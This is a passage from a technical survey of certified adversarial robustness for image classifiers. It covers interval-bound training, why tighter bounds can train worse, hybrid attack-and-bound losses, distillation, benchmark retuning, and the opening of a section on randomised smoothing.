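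For ℓ2 balls, semidefinite relaxations can also improve linear bounds. CROWN and its successors compute their linear bounds over the box around the ball, and in n dimensions the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the slopes of the linear bound and uses a semidefinite relaxation to recompute its constant for the ball alone, which adds one parameter per layer. For ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) on the disc of radius 1, the usual upper bound is (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, which reaches 1.71. Recomputing the constant reduces it from 1 to 0.71, which lowers the bound's maximum to 1.41, the exact maximum of the function.

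SDP-CROWN scales to a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 units. At an ℓ2 radius of 8/255, it certified 63.5% of 200 images, taking 73 seconds per image, while PGD attacks showed that at most 72.5% could be certified. β-CROWN certified 5%, taking 289 seconds per image. Multiplying the spectral norms of the layers certified 47.5% almost instantly, although Chiu and colleagues had trained the networks to keep this product small. On a small MNIST network, SDP-CROWN certified only 32.5% of the images, fewer than β-CROWN's 36%. The semidefinite method from *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) certified 53% on the same network, against a PGD limit of 54%, but it took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow for any of the larger networks.

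## Training on interval bounds, and why tighter bounds can train worse

Training needs a new bound for every image at every step, because the weights keep changing. The semidefinite programs for deep networks are too slow for this, since they take minutes per image. Interval bounds are fast enough, but they are usually too loose to prove anything about normally trained networks. Gowal and colleagues showed that this looseness matters much less if the network is trained on the interval bound, because training then adjusts the weights to make the bound tight.

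### The loss and the schedule

For each training image, IBP gives a lower limit on the correct class's logit and an upper limit on every other logit. Cross-entropy at these worst-case logits is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Gowal and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of this bound and the ordinary loss:

L = κ · (cross-entropy at the ordinary logits) + (1 − κ) · (cross-entropy at the worst-case logits).

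In the running example, the ordinary loss is about 0.07 and the IBP bound about 1.54, so κ = ½ gives L ≈ 0.80.

Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. On MNIST this lasts for 2,000 steps. Over the next 10,000 steps, ε rises linearly to its target while κ falls to ½ or 0, whichever gives the better result. ε must rise gradually because the intervals in a large network can otherwise become extremely wide. Without this gradual increase, no network that Gowal and colleagues trained on MNIST at ε = 0.4 got above 11.35% accuracy, about the same as giving every image the same label.

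The target can also exceed the radius at which the network will be certified. The best MNIST network at ε = 0.3 was trained with a target of 0.4.

### Certified error against earlier methods

The table compares the certified error of IBP-trained networks with the best earlier results. Gowal and colleagues checked their networks once with the interval bound alone and once with their exact solver, which fell back on linear programming if it ran out of time.

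| Data and radius | Best earlier result | IBP training, solver | IBP training, interval bound alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% | 2.92% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% | 8.21% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 46.11% | 49.98% | 55.88% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% | 68.44% |

The earlier result for MNIST at ε = 0.3 came from a method that trains networks to have few unstable ReLUs, so that an exact solver can check them quickly. The other three came from Wong and colleagues' linear-programming bound. (A different method had reached 73.33% on CIFAR-10 at a slightly smaller radius, 7.65/255.) The interval bound alone beats the earlier result in every row except CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so the improvement isn't due to the solver. In that row Wong and colleagues remained ahead, and Gowal and colleagues note that the linear-programming method generally works better at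 small radii.

IBP training is also much faster. The times below are for one pass over the MNIST training data with a small network on one GPU.

| Training method | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 |
| IBP | 3.5 |
| Against PGD attacks (seven steps) | 8.5 |
| Wong and colleagues, with 50 random projections | About 120 |

This speed made larger networks practical. Gowal and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 network had 230,000 hidden units, and they could not run Wong and colleagues' method on it. They also trained a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Its certified error at ε = 1/255 was 93.87%. This is a weak result, but a classifier that always gives the same answer would have an error of 99.9% on the 1,000 classes, and it was the first proof of robustness on ImageNet for this kind of perturbation.

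### How the network adapts, and what it loses

The running example shows how training can tighten a bound. Let a be the size of the weight on x2, so that

f = ReLU(x1 + a·x2) + ReLU(x1 − a·x2),

with a = 1 in the original network. For any a from 0 to 1, the true maximum of f over the square is 2, but the IBP bound is 2 + 2a. Gradient descent on the IBP loss therefore lowers a, even though this does nothing for the true worst case. Once a is below 0.35, the bound is below 2.7 and IBP certifies the prediction. At a = 0 the bound is exact, but f no longer depends on x2. If x2 helped to tell the classes apart, the network has lost that information.

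The table of certified errors shows the same tightening. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the solver certifies only 0.16 percentage points more of the images than the interval bound. On CIFAR-10 the difference is 0.48 points at ε = 8/255 but 5.9 points at ε = 2/255. This pattern fits the finding by Mao and colleagues that the size of the boxes used to train a network largely determines how tight its interval bounds become.

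IBP training greatly reduces standard accuracy on harder data. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the IBP-trained network misclassified 50.51% of the unperturbed test images, compared with 16.66% for ordinary training and 20.33% for training against PGD. On the reduced ImageNet, standard error rose from 48.84% with ordinary training to 84.04% with IBP. On MNIST, it rose only from 0.65% to 1.66%.

Mao and colleagues explain part of this loss by working out which functions a network can compute while its interval bounds stay exact. In a two-layer linear network with no zero weights, the bounds are exact only if all paths from any one input to any one output have the same sign. Suppose the first output rises with both x1 and x2, and the second rises with x1. Multiplying the signs along the paths shows that the second output must also rise with x2. The network therefore can't compute x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 together,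 which an unrestricted linear network can do easily. With d inputs and d outputs, there are d² signs, one for each input-output pair, and training can choose only 2d − 1 of them freely, or 199 out of 10,000 when d = 100.

Setting weights to zero can avoid this restriction, but it leaves the network with fewer connections. Gowal and colleagues found that the filters of their IBP-trained networks were extremely sparse, and concluded that IBP strongly limits a network's capacity. This is one reason larger networks do better under IBP training. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, extra width improved certified accuracy, but extra depth did not.

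De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, writes that even with the newer losses that combine attacks with interval bounds, certifiable networks still have much lower standard accuracy than networks trained against attacks.

### The paradox

In practice, training on tighter bounds often gives worse networks, although a tighter bound should reduce this loss. In the running example, the linear-programming bound on f is 2 + a, which falls below 2.7 at a = 0.7. Training on this bound could therefore leave twice as much weight on x2 as training on IBP.

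Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, tested this by training the same small convolutional network on MNIST with five bounds. They used the same bound to train and certify each network, at ε = 0.3. They measured each bound's tightness on a network with ordinary training, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so a higher value means a tighter bound.

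| Bound | Tightness | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 89.7% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 87.9% |
| CROWN with IBP limits | 2.15 | 75.4% | 84.5% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 3.00 | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | 84.3% |

The second bound, hBox, back-substitutes through affine layers and stable ReLUs, but replaces each unstable ReLU with its interval. The third uses IBP to bound the hidden units and CROWN to bound the output.

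The CROWN-trained network is less robust than the IBP-trained one. PGD reduced its accuracy to 84.3% (last column), so no sound verifier could certify more than that, whereas IBP certified 86.8% on the network trained with it. The network trained on Wong and Kolter's bound kept 87.0% accuracy under PGD, so on these figures it could still be more robust than the IBP-trained network.

IBP also gave the highest certified accuracy on street-view house numbers and CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Jovanović and colleagues tested six combinations of dataset and network at large radii, and IBP was best in all but one, where it trailed by 0.7 percentage points. At small radii the paradox mostly disappears. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a fully connected network reached 89.5% with IBP, 91.6% with CROWN and 92.5% with Wong and Kolter's bound. Wong and colleagues similarly led on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

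### Why a perfect optimiser would not have this problem

Jovanović and colleagues prove that the paradox comes from the search for good weights rather than from the bounds themselves, at least when one bound is tighter than another on every network. With the weights that give the highest certified accuracy under the looser bound, the tighter bound certifies every image that the looser one does, and possibly more. The best weights for the tighter bound do at least as well. An optimiser that always found the best weights would therefore never lose certified accuracy by switching to the tighter bound.

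The theorem applies to hBox, which is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network, yet training with hBox produced a worse network. The theorem doesn't apply directly to CROWN, which is tighter than IBP on most networks but not all. On the IBP-trained MNIST network, IBP certified 86.8% of the images and CROWN certified fewer than half. But a verifier could compute both bounds for each image and keep the better one. This combined bound is never looser than IBP, so with perfect optimisation, training with it would work at least as well as training with IBP.

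### Jumps in the bound

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps and relies on the loss changing gradually too. CROWN's bound can jump, because the slope of its lower line switches between 0 and 1. For example, suppose the input to an unstable ReLU has lower limit l = −1 and upper limit u. While u is at most 1, CROWN uses a slope of 0, and its lower bound on the ReLU's output is 0, which is exact. When u passes 1, the slope becomes 1 and the lower bound falls to −1. An arbitrarily small change in one weight can cause this drop.

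Jovanović and colleagues show the effect on training with the function ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the parameter that training adjusts. The ReLU's limits are w − 1 and w + 1, and for every w between −1 and 1 the true minimum of the function is 1. The bounds behave differently:

| Lower bound | w from −1 to 0 | w just above 0 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
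| CROWN | 1 | Just above 0 | 0.5 |
| Wong and Kolter | Falls from 1 to 0.5 | Just above 0.5 | 0.625 |

For w just below 0, CROWN's bound is flat, so its gradient gives no information about the drop ahead. Wong and Kolter's bound is looser than CROWN's on the left but has no jump, because its slope u/(u − l) changes gradually.

The bound from hBox jumps when a ReLU becomes stable. Suppose two identical units both compute ReLU(x + w) for x between −1 and 1, so their difference is always 0. While the units are unstable, hBox treats them as independent and gives a lower bound of −1 − w on the difference, which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both units are always on, the terms cancel and the bound becomes exact. Below w = 1, following the gradient to improve the bound lowers w, which tightens the bound slightly but moves w away from 1, where the bound would be exact.

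### Sensitivity to the weights

Wong and Kolter's bound has no jumps but still trains badly. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity, their term for how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. They shift the first layer's weights by a distance δ along the gradient and treat the output bound as a function of δ. Under IBP this function is piecewise linear, because each later layer only adds, scales or clips the intervals.

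Wong and Kolter's bound and CROWN multiply by u/(u − l), where the limits u and l both depend on δ. Each layer multiplies more of these fractions together, so the result is a ratio of two polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth. With two hidden layers of 100 units, the degree can be as high as 60,000. Such functions can have many local peaks and valleys where gradient descent gets stuck. But 60,000 is an upper limit, and a polynomial of high degree can still be almost straight over the range that matters.

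### Testing the explanation

Every bound that did worse than IBP in the table has jumps, high sensitivity or both. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because there are only five bounds and they differ in many other ways. Jovanović and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled experiment in which they deliberately loosened IBP. In one version, they widened every interval before a ReLU by a fixed amount ω on each side. In the others, the amount varies between 0 and ω, rising and then suddenly dropping back, with a chosen number of jumps per unit of length. The versions with jumps are always tighter than the continuous version, and all about equally tight. The table below gives certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3, averaged over four runs.

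| Version | ω = 0.01 | ω = 1 | ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 85.4% | 80.0% | 73.4% |
| 1 jump per unit | 85.8% | 81.8% | 78.3% |
| 100 jumps per unit | 86.1% | 79.9% | 68.0% |
| 1,000 jumps per unit | 86.1% | 57.0% | 11.3% |

Tiny jumps do no harm, a few large ones harm training less than the extra tightness helps it, and many large ones ruin it. This is good evidence that discontinuity can cause the problem, but not that it explains the whole gap between CROWN and IBP.

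Jovanović and colleagues tried many modifications to repair the tighter bounds, but none of them trained better than IBP. For example, holding CROWN's lower slope at 1 removes the switch between slopes but creates a new jump at u = 0, where the unit turns off and its lower bound changes from l to 0. Keeping the slope at 1 even for units that are off removes that jump too, but makes the bound extremely loose.

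### Smoothing the loss

Another approach keeps the same bound but smooths the training loss. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replace the loss at the current weights with its average over random Gaussian changes to the weights. They prove that this average has no jumps and that its local minima are shallower. In the example with ReLU(x + w) + 1, the sudden drop at w = 0 becomes a slope that gradient descent can follow from a distance. Too little noise barely smooths the jumps, while too much flattens the useful minima along with the bad ones.

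Computing the average exactly would take too much computation, so they estimate its gradient. Their first method, PGPE, measures the loss with a random change added to the weights and again with the same change subtracted from the original weights, then compares the two losses. Repeating this for 128 random changes shows roughly which direction lowers the average loss. The method never differentiates the bound, so it can detect a jump between the two sets of weights.

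The table compares it with ordinary gradient descent on a small convolutional network. Balauca and colleagues used the same branch-and-bound verifier for every network, so differences in certified accuracy come from training.

| Data and radius | IBP, ordinary | CROWN, ordinary | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
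| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

IBP performs best in all four settings with ordinary gradients, but smoothing makes CROWN the best in all of them, as expected from the explanation. The clearest case is MNIST at ε = 0.3, where smoothing raised CROWN's certified accuracy by 7.6 percentage points.

However, the reversal happened partly because IBP got worse. It lost three to five points in every setting, probably because 128 random directions give only a crude estimate of the gradient for a network with many thousands of weights. The smoothed runs also started from a network already trained against PGD, while the ordinary runs did not, so smoothing was not the only difference. At the two larger radii, ordinary IBP training still gave the best result overall. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii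 require the stronger restrictions that IBP places on the weights.

Their second method, RGS, averages the ordinary gradients at two randomly perturbed copies of the weights. It is up to 40 times faster than PGPE. In theory it is a weaker test of the explanation, because a gradient on either side of a jump contains no information about the jump, and averaging such gradients doesn't restore it. It nevertheless worked well on a deeper network with five layers. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the results were:

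| Training | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, ordinary gradients | 54.92% | 45.36% |
| CROWN, ordinary gradients | 65.43% | 53.16% |
| CROWN, averaged gradients | 67.88% | 54.91% |

Most of the gain over IBP came from CROWN, and smoothing added less than two points of certified accuracy. The paradox did not arise in this setting, which again suggests that it occurs mainly at large radii. The tighter bound also made up for a smaller network. A wider five-layer network with 1.25 million parameters, trained on CROWN with averaged gradients, reached 59.34% certified accuracy, while a seven-layer network with 17.2 million parameters reached 55.99% with IBP. Training the seven-layer network on CROWN was still too computationally demanding.

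### CROWN-IBP

CROWN-IBP is a compromise between IBP and CROWN. It uses IBP to bound the hidden units and substitutes back only from the output, so its computation grows linearly with depth instead of quadratically. On its own, it has the same faults as CROWN and usually trains worse than IBP.

The full training method therefore starts with the CROWN-IBP bound and gradually shifts the loss to the plain IBP bound while ε rises. This gives the network a tighter bound early on, when IBP is loosest, and a final loss without jumps. Gowal and colleagues had suggested using tighter bounds early for this reason. The table gives the certified accuracies that Jovanović and colleagues measured.

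| Data, radius and network | IBP | CROWN-IBP bound throughout | Gradual shift to IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3, fully connected | 74.0% | 70.5% | 77.9% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3, convolutional | 86.8% | 75.4% | 86.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.3, fully connected | 40.4% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.3, convolutional | 52.0% | 40.0% | 50.9% |
| House numbers, ε = 8/255, convolutional | 28.9% | 27.5% | 29.3% |
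| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, convolutional | 29.0% | 24.3% | 30.3% |

The gradual shift beats the fixed CROWN-IBP bound in every row and IBP in four of the six. It clearly beats IBP only on the two fully connected networks. The differences on the convolutional networks are small, and chance may explain some of them. When Jovanović and colleagues repeated IBP training on the convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with ten random seeds, certified accuracy differed by about two percentage points between the best and worst runs.

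## Training on attacks and bounds together

Training against an attack minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while IBP training minimises an upper bound that is usually far too high. The strongest recent methods for ℓ∞ certificates therefore train on a loss between the two. This loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, so the certificate comes from running branch and bound on the trained network.

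### A small box around the attack point

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, introduced SABR, which applies interval bounds to a small part of the perturbation ball. For each training image, it takes four steps:

- Run PGD to find a point in the ball with a high loss.
- Choose a smaller radius τ = λε, where λ is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1.
- Move the attack point just far enough inwards that a box of radius τ around it fits inside the ball.
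- Compute IBP bounds on the margins over this small box and put them into cross-entropy.

If PGD stops at (1, 0) in the running example and λ = 0.1, the centre moves to (0.9, 0). Then x1 lies between 0.8 and 1, and x2 lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Each pre-activation is at most 1.1, which gives f ≤ 2.2 and a loss of about 0.47. The true worst case is 0.40, and IBP on the whole ball gives 1.54.

The result depends on the attack. If PGD gets stuck at (−0.5, 0), both ReLUs are off throughout the small box, and the SABR loss is 0.07, well below the true worst case.

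SABR penalises large weights much less than IBP does. If a is again the size of the weight on x2, a successful attack gives a SABR bound on f of 2 + 2λa, compared with 2 + 2a for IBP. At a = 1 and λ = 0.1, the gradient that pushes a down is about a twentieth of its size under IBP, so the network can keep using x2. IBP can certify the network only if a is below 0.35, but branch and bound finds that the exact maximum of f is 2 and certifies the network even when a is larger.

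In deep networks, shrinking the box tightens the bounds more than proportionally. Müller and colleagues proved that if a layer's pre-activations are more often negative than positive, the average interval width after the ReLUs grows faster than the width before them. The ReLU reduces a narrow interval around a negative value to zero, but a wide one extends into positive values, which the ReLU leaves unchanged.

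They compared the ReLUs of three networks trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, using interval bounds to count the unstable ones:

| Training | On at the original image | Unstable within the ball |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2% | 1.2% |
| SABR | 35.9% | 3.7% |
| PGD | 36.5% | 65.5% |

The SABR network uses almost as many of its units as the PGD-trained one, yet has few enough unstable ReLUs for branch and bound to handle. Its standard accuracy was 79.24% and its certified accuracy 62.84%, against 66.84% and 52.85% for the best earlier IBP training. IBP-R, an earlier method that also combined attacks with interval bounds, certified 61.97% at this radius. At 8/255, however, it certified only 27.87%, compared with 35.13% for SABR.

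The choice of verifier matters much more after combined training than after IBP training. Müller and colleagues found little difference between verifiers at λ = 1, which is IBP training. As λ fell, the accuracy that IBP could certify dropped quickly, while the accuracy that branch and bound could certify rose before it fell.

### Averaging margins or losses

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) showed that simple weighted averages work as well as the small box. Let m be the list of margins at the attack point, b the list of IBP lower bounds on the margins over the whole ball, and L the cross-entropy as a function of the margins. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the slopes α in linear bounds.

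CC-IBP averages the margins and then computes the loss:

L((1 − α)·m + α·b).

MTL-IBP computes both losses and averages them:

(1 − α)·L(m) + α·L(b).

A third version, Exp-IBP, averages the logarithms of the losses, which gives L(m)^(1−α) · L(b)^α.

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if it equals the attack loss at α = 0 and the IBP loss at α = 1, stays between these two for every α, and rises continuously with α. All three averages qualify, and so does SABR with λ as the weight. Purely adversarial training (α = 0) produces networks that are very hard to verify, while IBP training (α = 1) produces networks that are easy to verify but have low standard accuracy.

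The table gives the losses for the running example when the attack finds the true worst case. SABR and CC-IBP happen to have the same loss here because both give a margin of 0.7 − 2α.

| α | SABR and CC-IBP | Exp-IBP | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 |

The MTL-IBP loss is never below the CC-IBP or Exp-IBP loss at the same α, so it needs a smaller α for a similar effect. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the best α was around 0.01 for CC-IBP and between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP. At 8/255, it was around 0.5 for all three. Branch and bound is less effective at large radii, so more of the network's verifiability has to come from training.

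The MTL-IBP loss closely resembles the one Gowal and colleagues used for IBP training, with the attack loss in place of the ordinary loss. At small radii, the main difference is the weight on the interval bound. Gowal and colleagues ended training with a weight of at least ½, over fifty times the best value for MTL-IBP at 2/255.

With such small weights, the certificate depends heavily on the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues list the accuracy that CROWN alone certifies for the original MTL-IBP networks. At 2/255 it is 51.35%, compared with 63.24% with branch and bound. At 8/255 the figures are 34.64% and 35.44%.

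### A closer estimate does not always train better

The usual argument for these methods is that a loss between the attack loss and the upper bound estimates the true worst-case loss better than either does. De Palma and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images held out from training. They approximated the true worst-case loss with the upper bound that branch and bound reached after 15 seconds on each margin.

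The training losses closest to the branch-and-bound value did not produce the networks with the best balance of standard and worst-case loss. At 2/255, the best networks came from training losses that were above this value on average, and at 8/255 from losses that were below it. The result at 2/255 is stronger evidence because the branch-and-bound value is an upper bound, so a loss above it must also be above the true worst-case loss. At 8/255, the training loss could be below the bound and still be close to the true loss.

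α therefore seems better understood as setting how strongly training simplifies the network for the verifier. Its best value depends on the radius and the verifier, and has to be found by experiment.

### Retuning the methods on equal terms

That dependence on tuning makes published comparisons unreliable, since researchers usually tune their own method carefully and copy older results from earlier papers. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, put the main methods into one library, corrected errors in how earlier code normalised the data inside the network, and tuned every method systematically. They used the same seven-layer convolutional network and the same branch-and-bound verifier for every method. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

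| Method | 2/255, as first reported | 2/255, retuned | 8/255, as first reported | 8/255, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 52.85% | 55.99% | 34.97% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 57.11% | 33.38% | 32.59% |
| SABR | 62.84% | 63.61% | 35.13% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 63.24% | 64.41% | 35.44% | 35.41% |

At 2/255, the newer methods keep a large lead. At 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead over plain IBP shrinks from 0.47 percentage points to 0.13, although its standard accuracy is still almost six points higher. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best method's lead over IBP in certified accuracy shrinks from 0.52 points to 0.15.

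Mao and colleagues also measured how tight each network's interval bounds were. At small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest bounds, with a tightness close to zero. At large radii, tightness and certified accuracy had no clear relationship, so simply weakening the pressure from IBP does not help there.

Different methods also tend to fail on the same images. Of the 10,000 MNIST test images, 452 were not certified for any of six networks at ε = 0.3. If the networks failed independently, the expected number would be zero. Some images may be hard to certify for any method of this kind.

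### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Comparing one network per method can still mislead, because every method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared trade-off curves. A network is on a method's curve if no other network trained with that method is at least as good on both measures and better on one. To find the curves, they trained 300 networks per method in each setting, using an optimiser to choose up to about a dozen hyperparameters at once, and then ran α,β-CROWN on the most promising networks. The table gives two networks from each curve on CIFAR-10, with standard accuracy first and certified accuracy second.

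| Method | 2/255, higher standard | 2/255, higher certified | 8/255, higher standard | 8/255, higher certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 71.40 / 55.54 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 52.59 / 35.09 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.78 / 59.86 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 55.11 / 33.77 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| SABR | 81.96 / 64.11 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.95 / 63.99 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 55.29 / 34.49 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

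Earlier advances look smaller on this evidence. At 2/255, MTL-IBP certified 9.3 points more than CROWN-IBP in the original papers, but the difference between their best networks in this table is 3.6 points. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined curve, and plain IBP has the highest certified accuracy in the table.

CROWN-IBP gained the most from retuning at 2/255. Its best networks at that radius kept a substantial share of the tighter CROWN-IBP bound until the end of training, while those with the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 switched almost entirely to interval bounds. This fits the earlier finding that training with tighter bounds works badly mainly at large radii.

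Kaulen and colleagues conclude that SABR is better for high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP for strong certificates. The CIFAR-10 results at 2/255 clearly support only the first claim, because MTL-IBP leads in certified accuracy by 0.1 points and Kaulen and colleagues count differences below 0.5 points as insignificant. The pattern is clearer on TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) at ε = 1/255, where SABR reached 42.10% standard and 27.42% certified accuracy, and MTL-IBP reached 39.75% and 30.67%.

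All these figures are probably somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly tune on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues set aside a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images and tuned on those instead, every curve at 2/255 was worse.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Distillation can give certifiable networks some of the accuracy of adversarially trained ones. The outputs of an adversarially trained network, the teacher, guide the training of a second network, the student.

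De Palma applied this to the features, the values that enter the last layer. His method, CC-Dist, adds a term to the CC-IBP loss that pulls the student's features towards the teacher's, even when an attacker changes the student's input. For each feature, it shrinks the student's IBP interval over the ball towards the value at the attack point, using the same α as CC-IBP. The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's value on the unperturbed image to the farther end of the shrunken interval.

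The table compares averages over six runs, with standard accuracy first and certified accuracy second.

| Data and radius | CC-IBP | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 / 63.51 | 81.59 / 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 55.18 / 35.05 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 / 26.45 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.41 / 13.56 | 28.62 / 14.12 |

The gains on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet are much larger than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, only standard accuracy clearly improved. On the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, the verifier certified 1.2% for the teacher and 64.4% for the student, so learning from the teacher did not make the student as hard to verify.

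Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the teacher's class probabilities instead. Their loss, AD-CERT, is

(1 − α)·KL(teacher at x, student at the attack point) + α·L(b),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP and leaves the interval term unchanged.

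The teacher gives the student a finite target for the margin between its logits, whereas cross-entropy with the correct label keeps falling as the margin grows. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 90% and 10%, the divergence is smallest when the student's logits for them differ by log 9, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the training loss smoother.

AD-CERT reached 79.21% standard and 65.08% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255. The certified figures are about 0.5 and 0.3 points above those of the best CC-Dist networks, gaps small enough that chance could explain them. In a direct comparison with the same teacher at 2/255, AD-CERT reached 65.20% certified accuracy and CC-Dist 59.80%. But Melis and colleagues ran CC-Dist with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and De Palma's own CC-Dist networks reached over 64%,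 so most of that gap probably comes from the settings or the teacher.

### The best results and the remaining gap

The next table compares the highest certified accuracies from the training studies above with results from EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training that Mao and colleagues ran on their seven-layer network. The EDAC column gives accuracy under attack, which is not a guarantee. Standard accuracy is in brackets.

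| Data and radius | Best certified | Method or origin | EDAC, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.53% (99.25%) | AD-CERT | 98.95% (99.58%) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.00% (98.52%) | IBP, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 95.02% (99.51%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.20% (79.21%) | AD-CERT, in the direct comparison with CC-Dist | 72.42% (89.18%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.84% (53.69%) | AD-CERT | 42.48% (78.95%) |
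| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 30.67% (39.75%) | MTL-IBP, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 33.16% (46.79%) |

On MNIST the gap has almost closed. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the certified network is about 7 points lower in robustness and 25 points lower in standard accuracy. Better verifiers would recover little of this. For the MTL-IBP network that Mao and colleagues trained at 8/255, attacks failed on 36.02% of the images and the verifier certified 35.41%, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.6 points. At 2/255 it could add up to 3.3 points.

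SortNet, which uses a different architecture, does better at 8/255. If no input coordinate changes by more than ε, none of its logits do either, so a margin above 2ε certifies the prediction without a verifier. SortNet reached 40.39% certified accuracy and 54.84% standard accuracy, and *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) raised the certified accuracy to 41.78% by adding generated training images. At 2/255, SortNet reached only 56.94% certified accuracy, well behind the best ReLU networks.

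The best networks without a guarantee are much further ahead. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) gives the highest accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 as 74% at radius 8/255, 32 points above the best certified accuracy. That network was trained on 300 million generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. EDAC reaches only 42.48% on the seven-layer network, so much of the 32-point gap probably comes from more data and a larger network, which have so far helped certified training much less.

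## Randomised smoothing: the certified radius and its proof

Interval bounds and convex relaxations are computed from a network's weights, and they become looser or slower to compute as the network grows. Randomised smoothing uses only the network's predictions. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common prediction. A small change to the input can only slightly change how often each prediction occurs, whatever the network computes, so a larger majority guarantees the same result under larger changes to the input.

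### The smoothed classifier

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is highest,

where η is Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

The certificate applies only to g. The base classifier f may still have adversarial examples very close to x, and its prediction at x can differ from g's. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy g, which means running f many times for each prediction. The proof assumes nothing about f, which can have any architecture and activations and doesn't have to be continuous.

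The base function doesn't have to be an image classifier either. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) treat a whole training procedure as the base function and randomly flip training labels instead of adding noise to an image. Their certificate shows that a prediction would be the same if an attacker had changed up to a given number of labels.

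Smoothing works because the noisy inputs before and after an attack come from overlapping distributions. If an attacker moves the input x by δ, the Gaussian distribution of its noisy copies also moves by δ and keeps its shape. When δ is half as long as σ, the probability of any region of the input space, whatever its shape, changes by at most about 20 percentage points. A class that wins 75% of the votes at x therefore still has a majority at x + δ.

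The noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. For a full-size ImageNet photograph, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has a Euclidean length of about 194, while the certified radii at this noise level are below 2.

### Three guarantees for the same classifier

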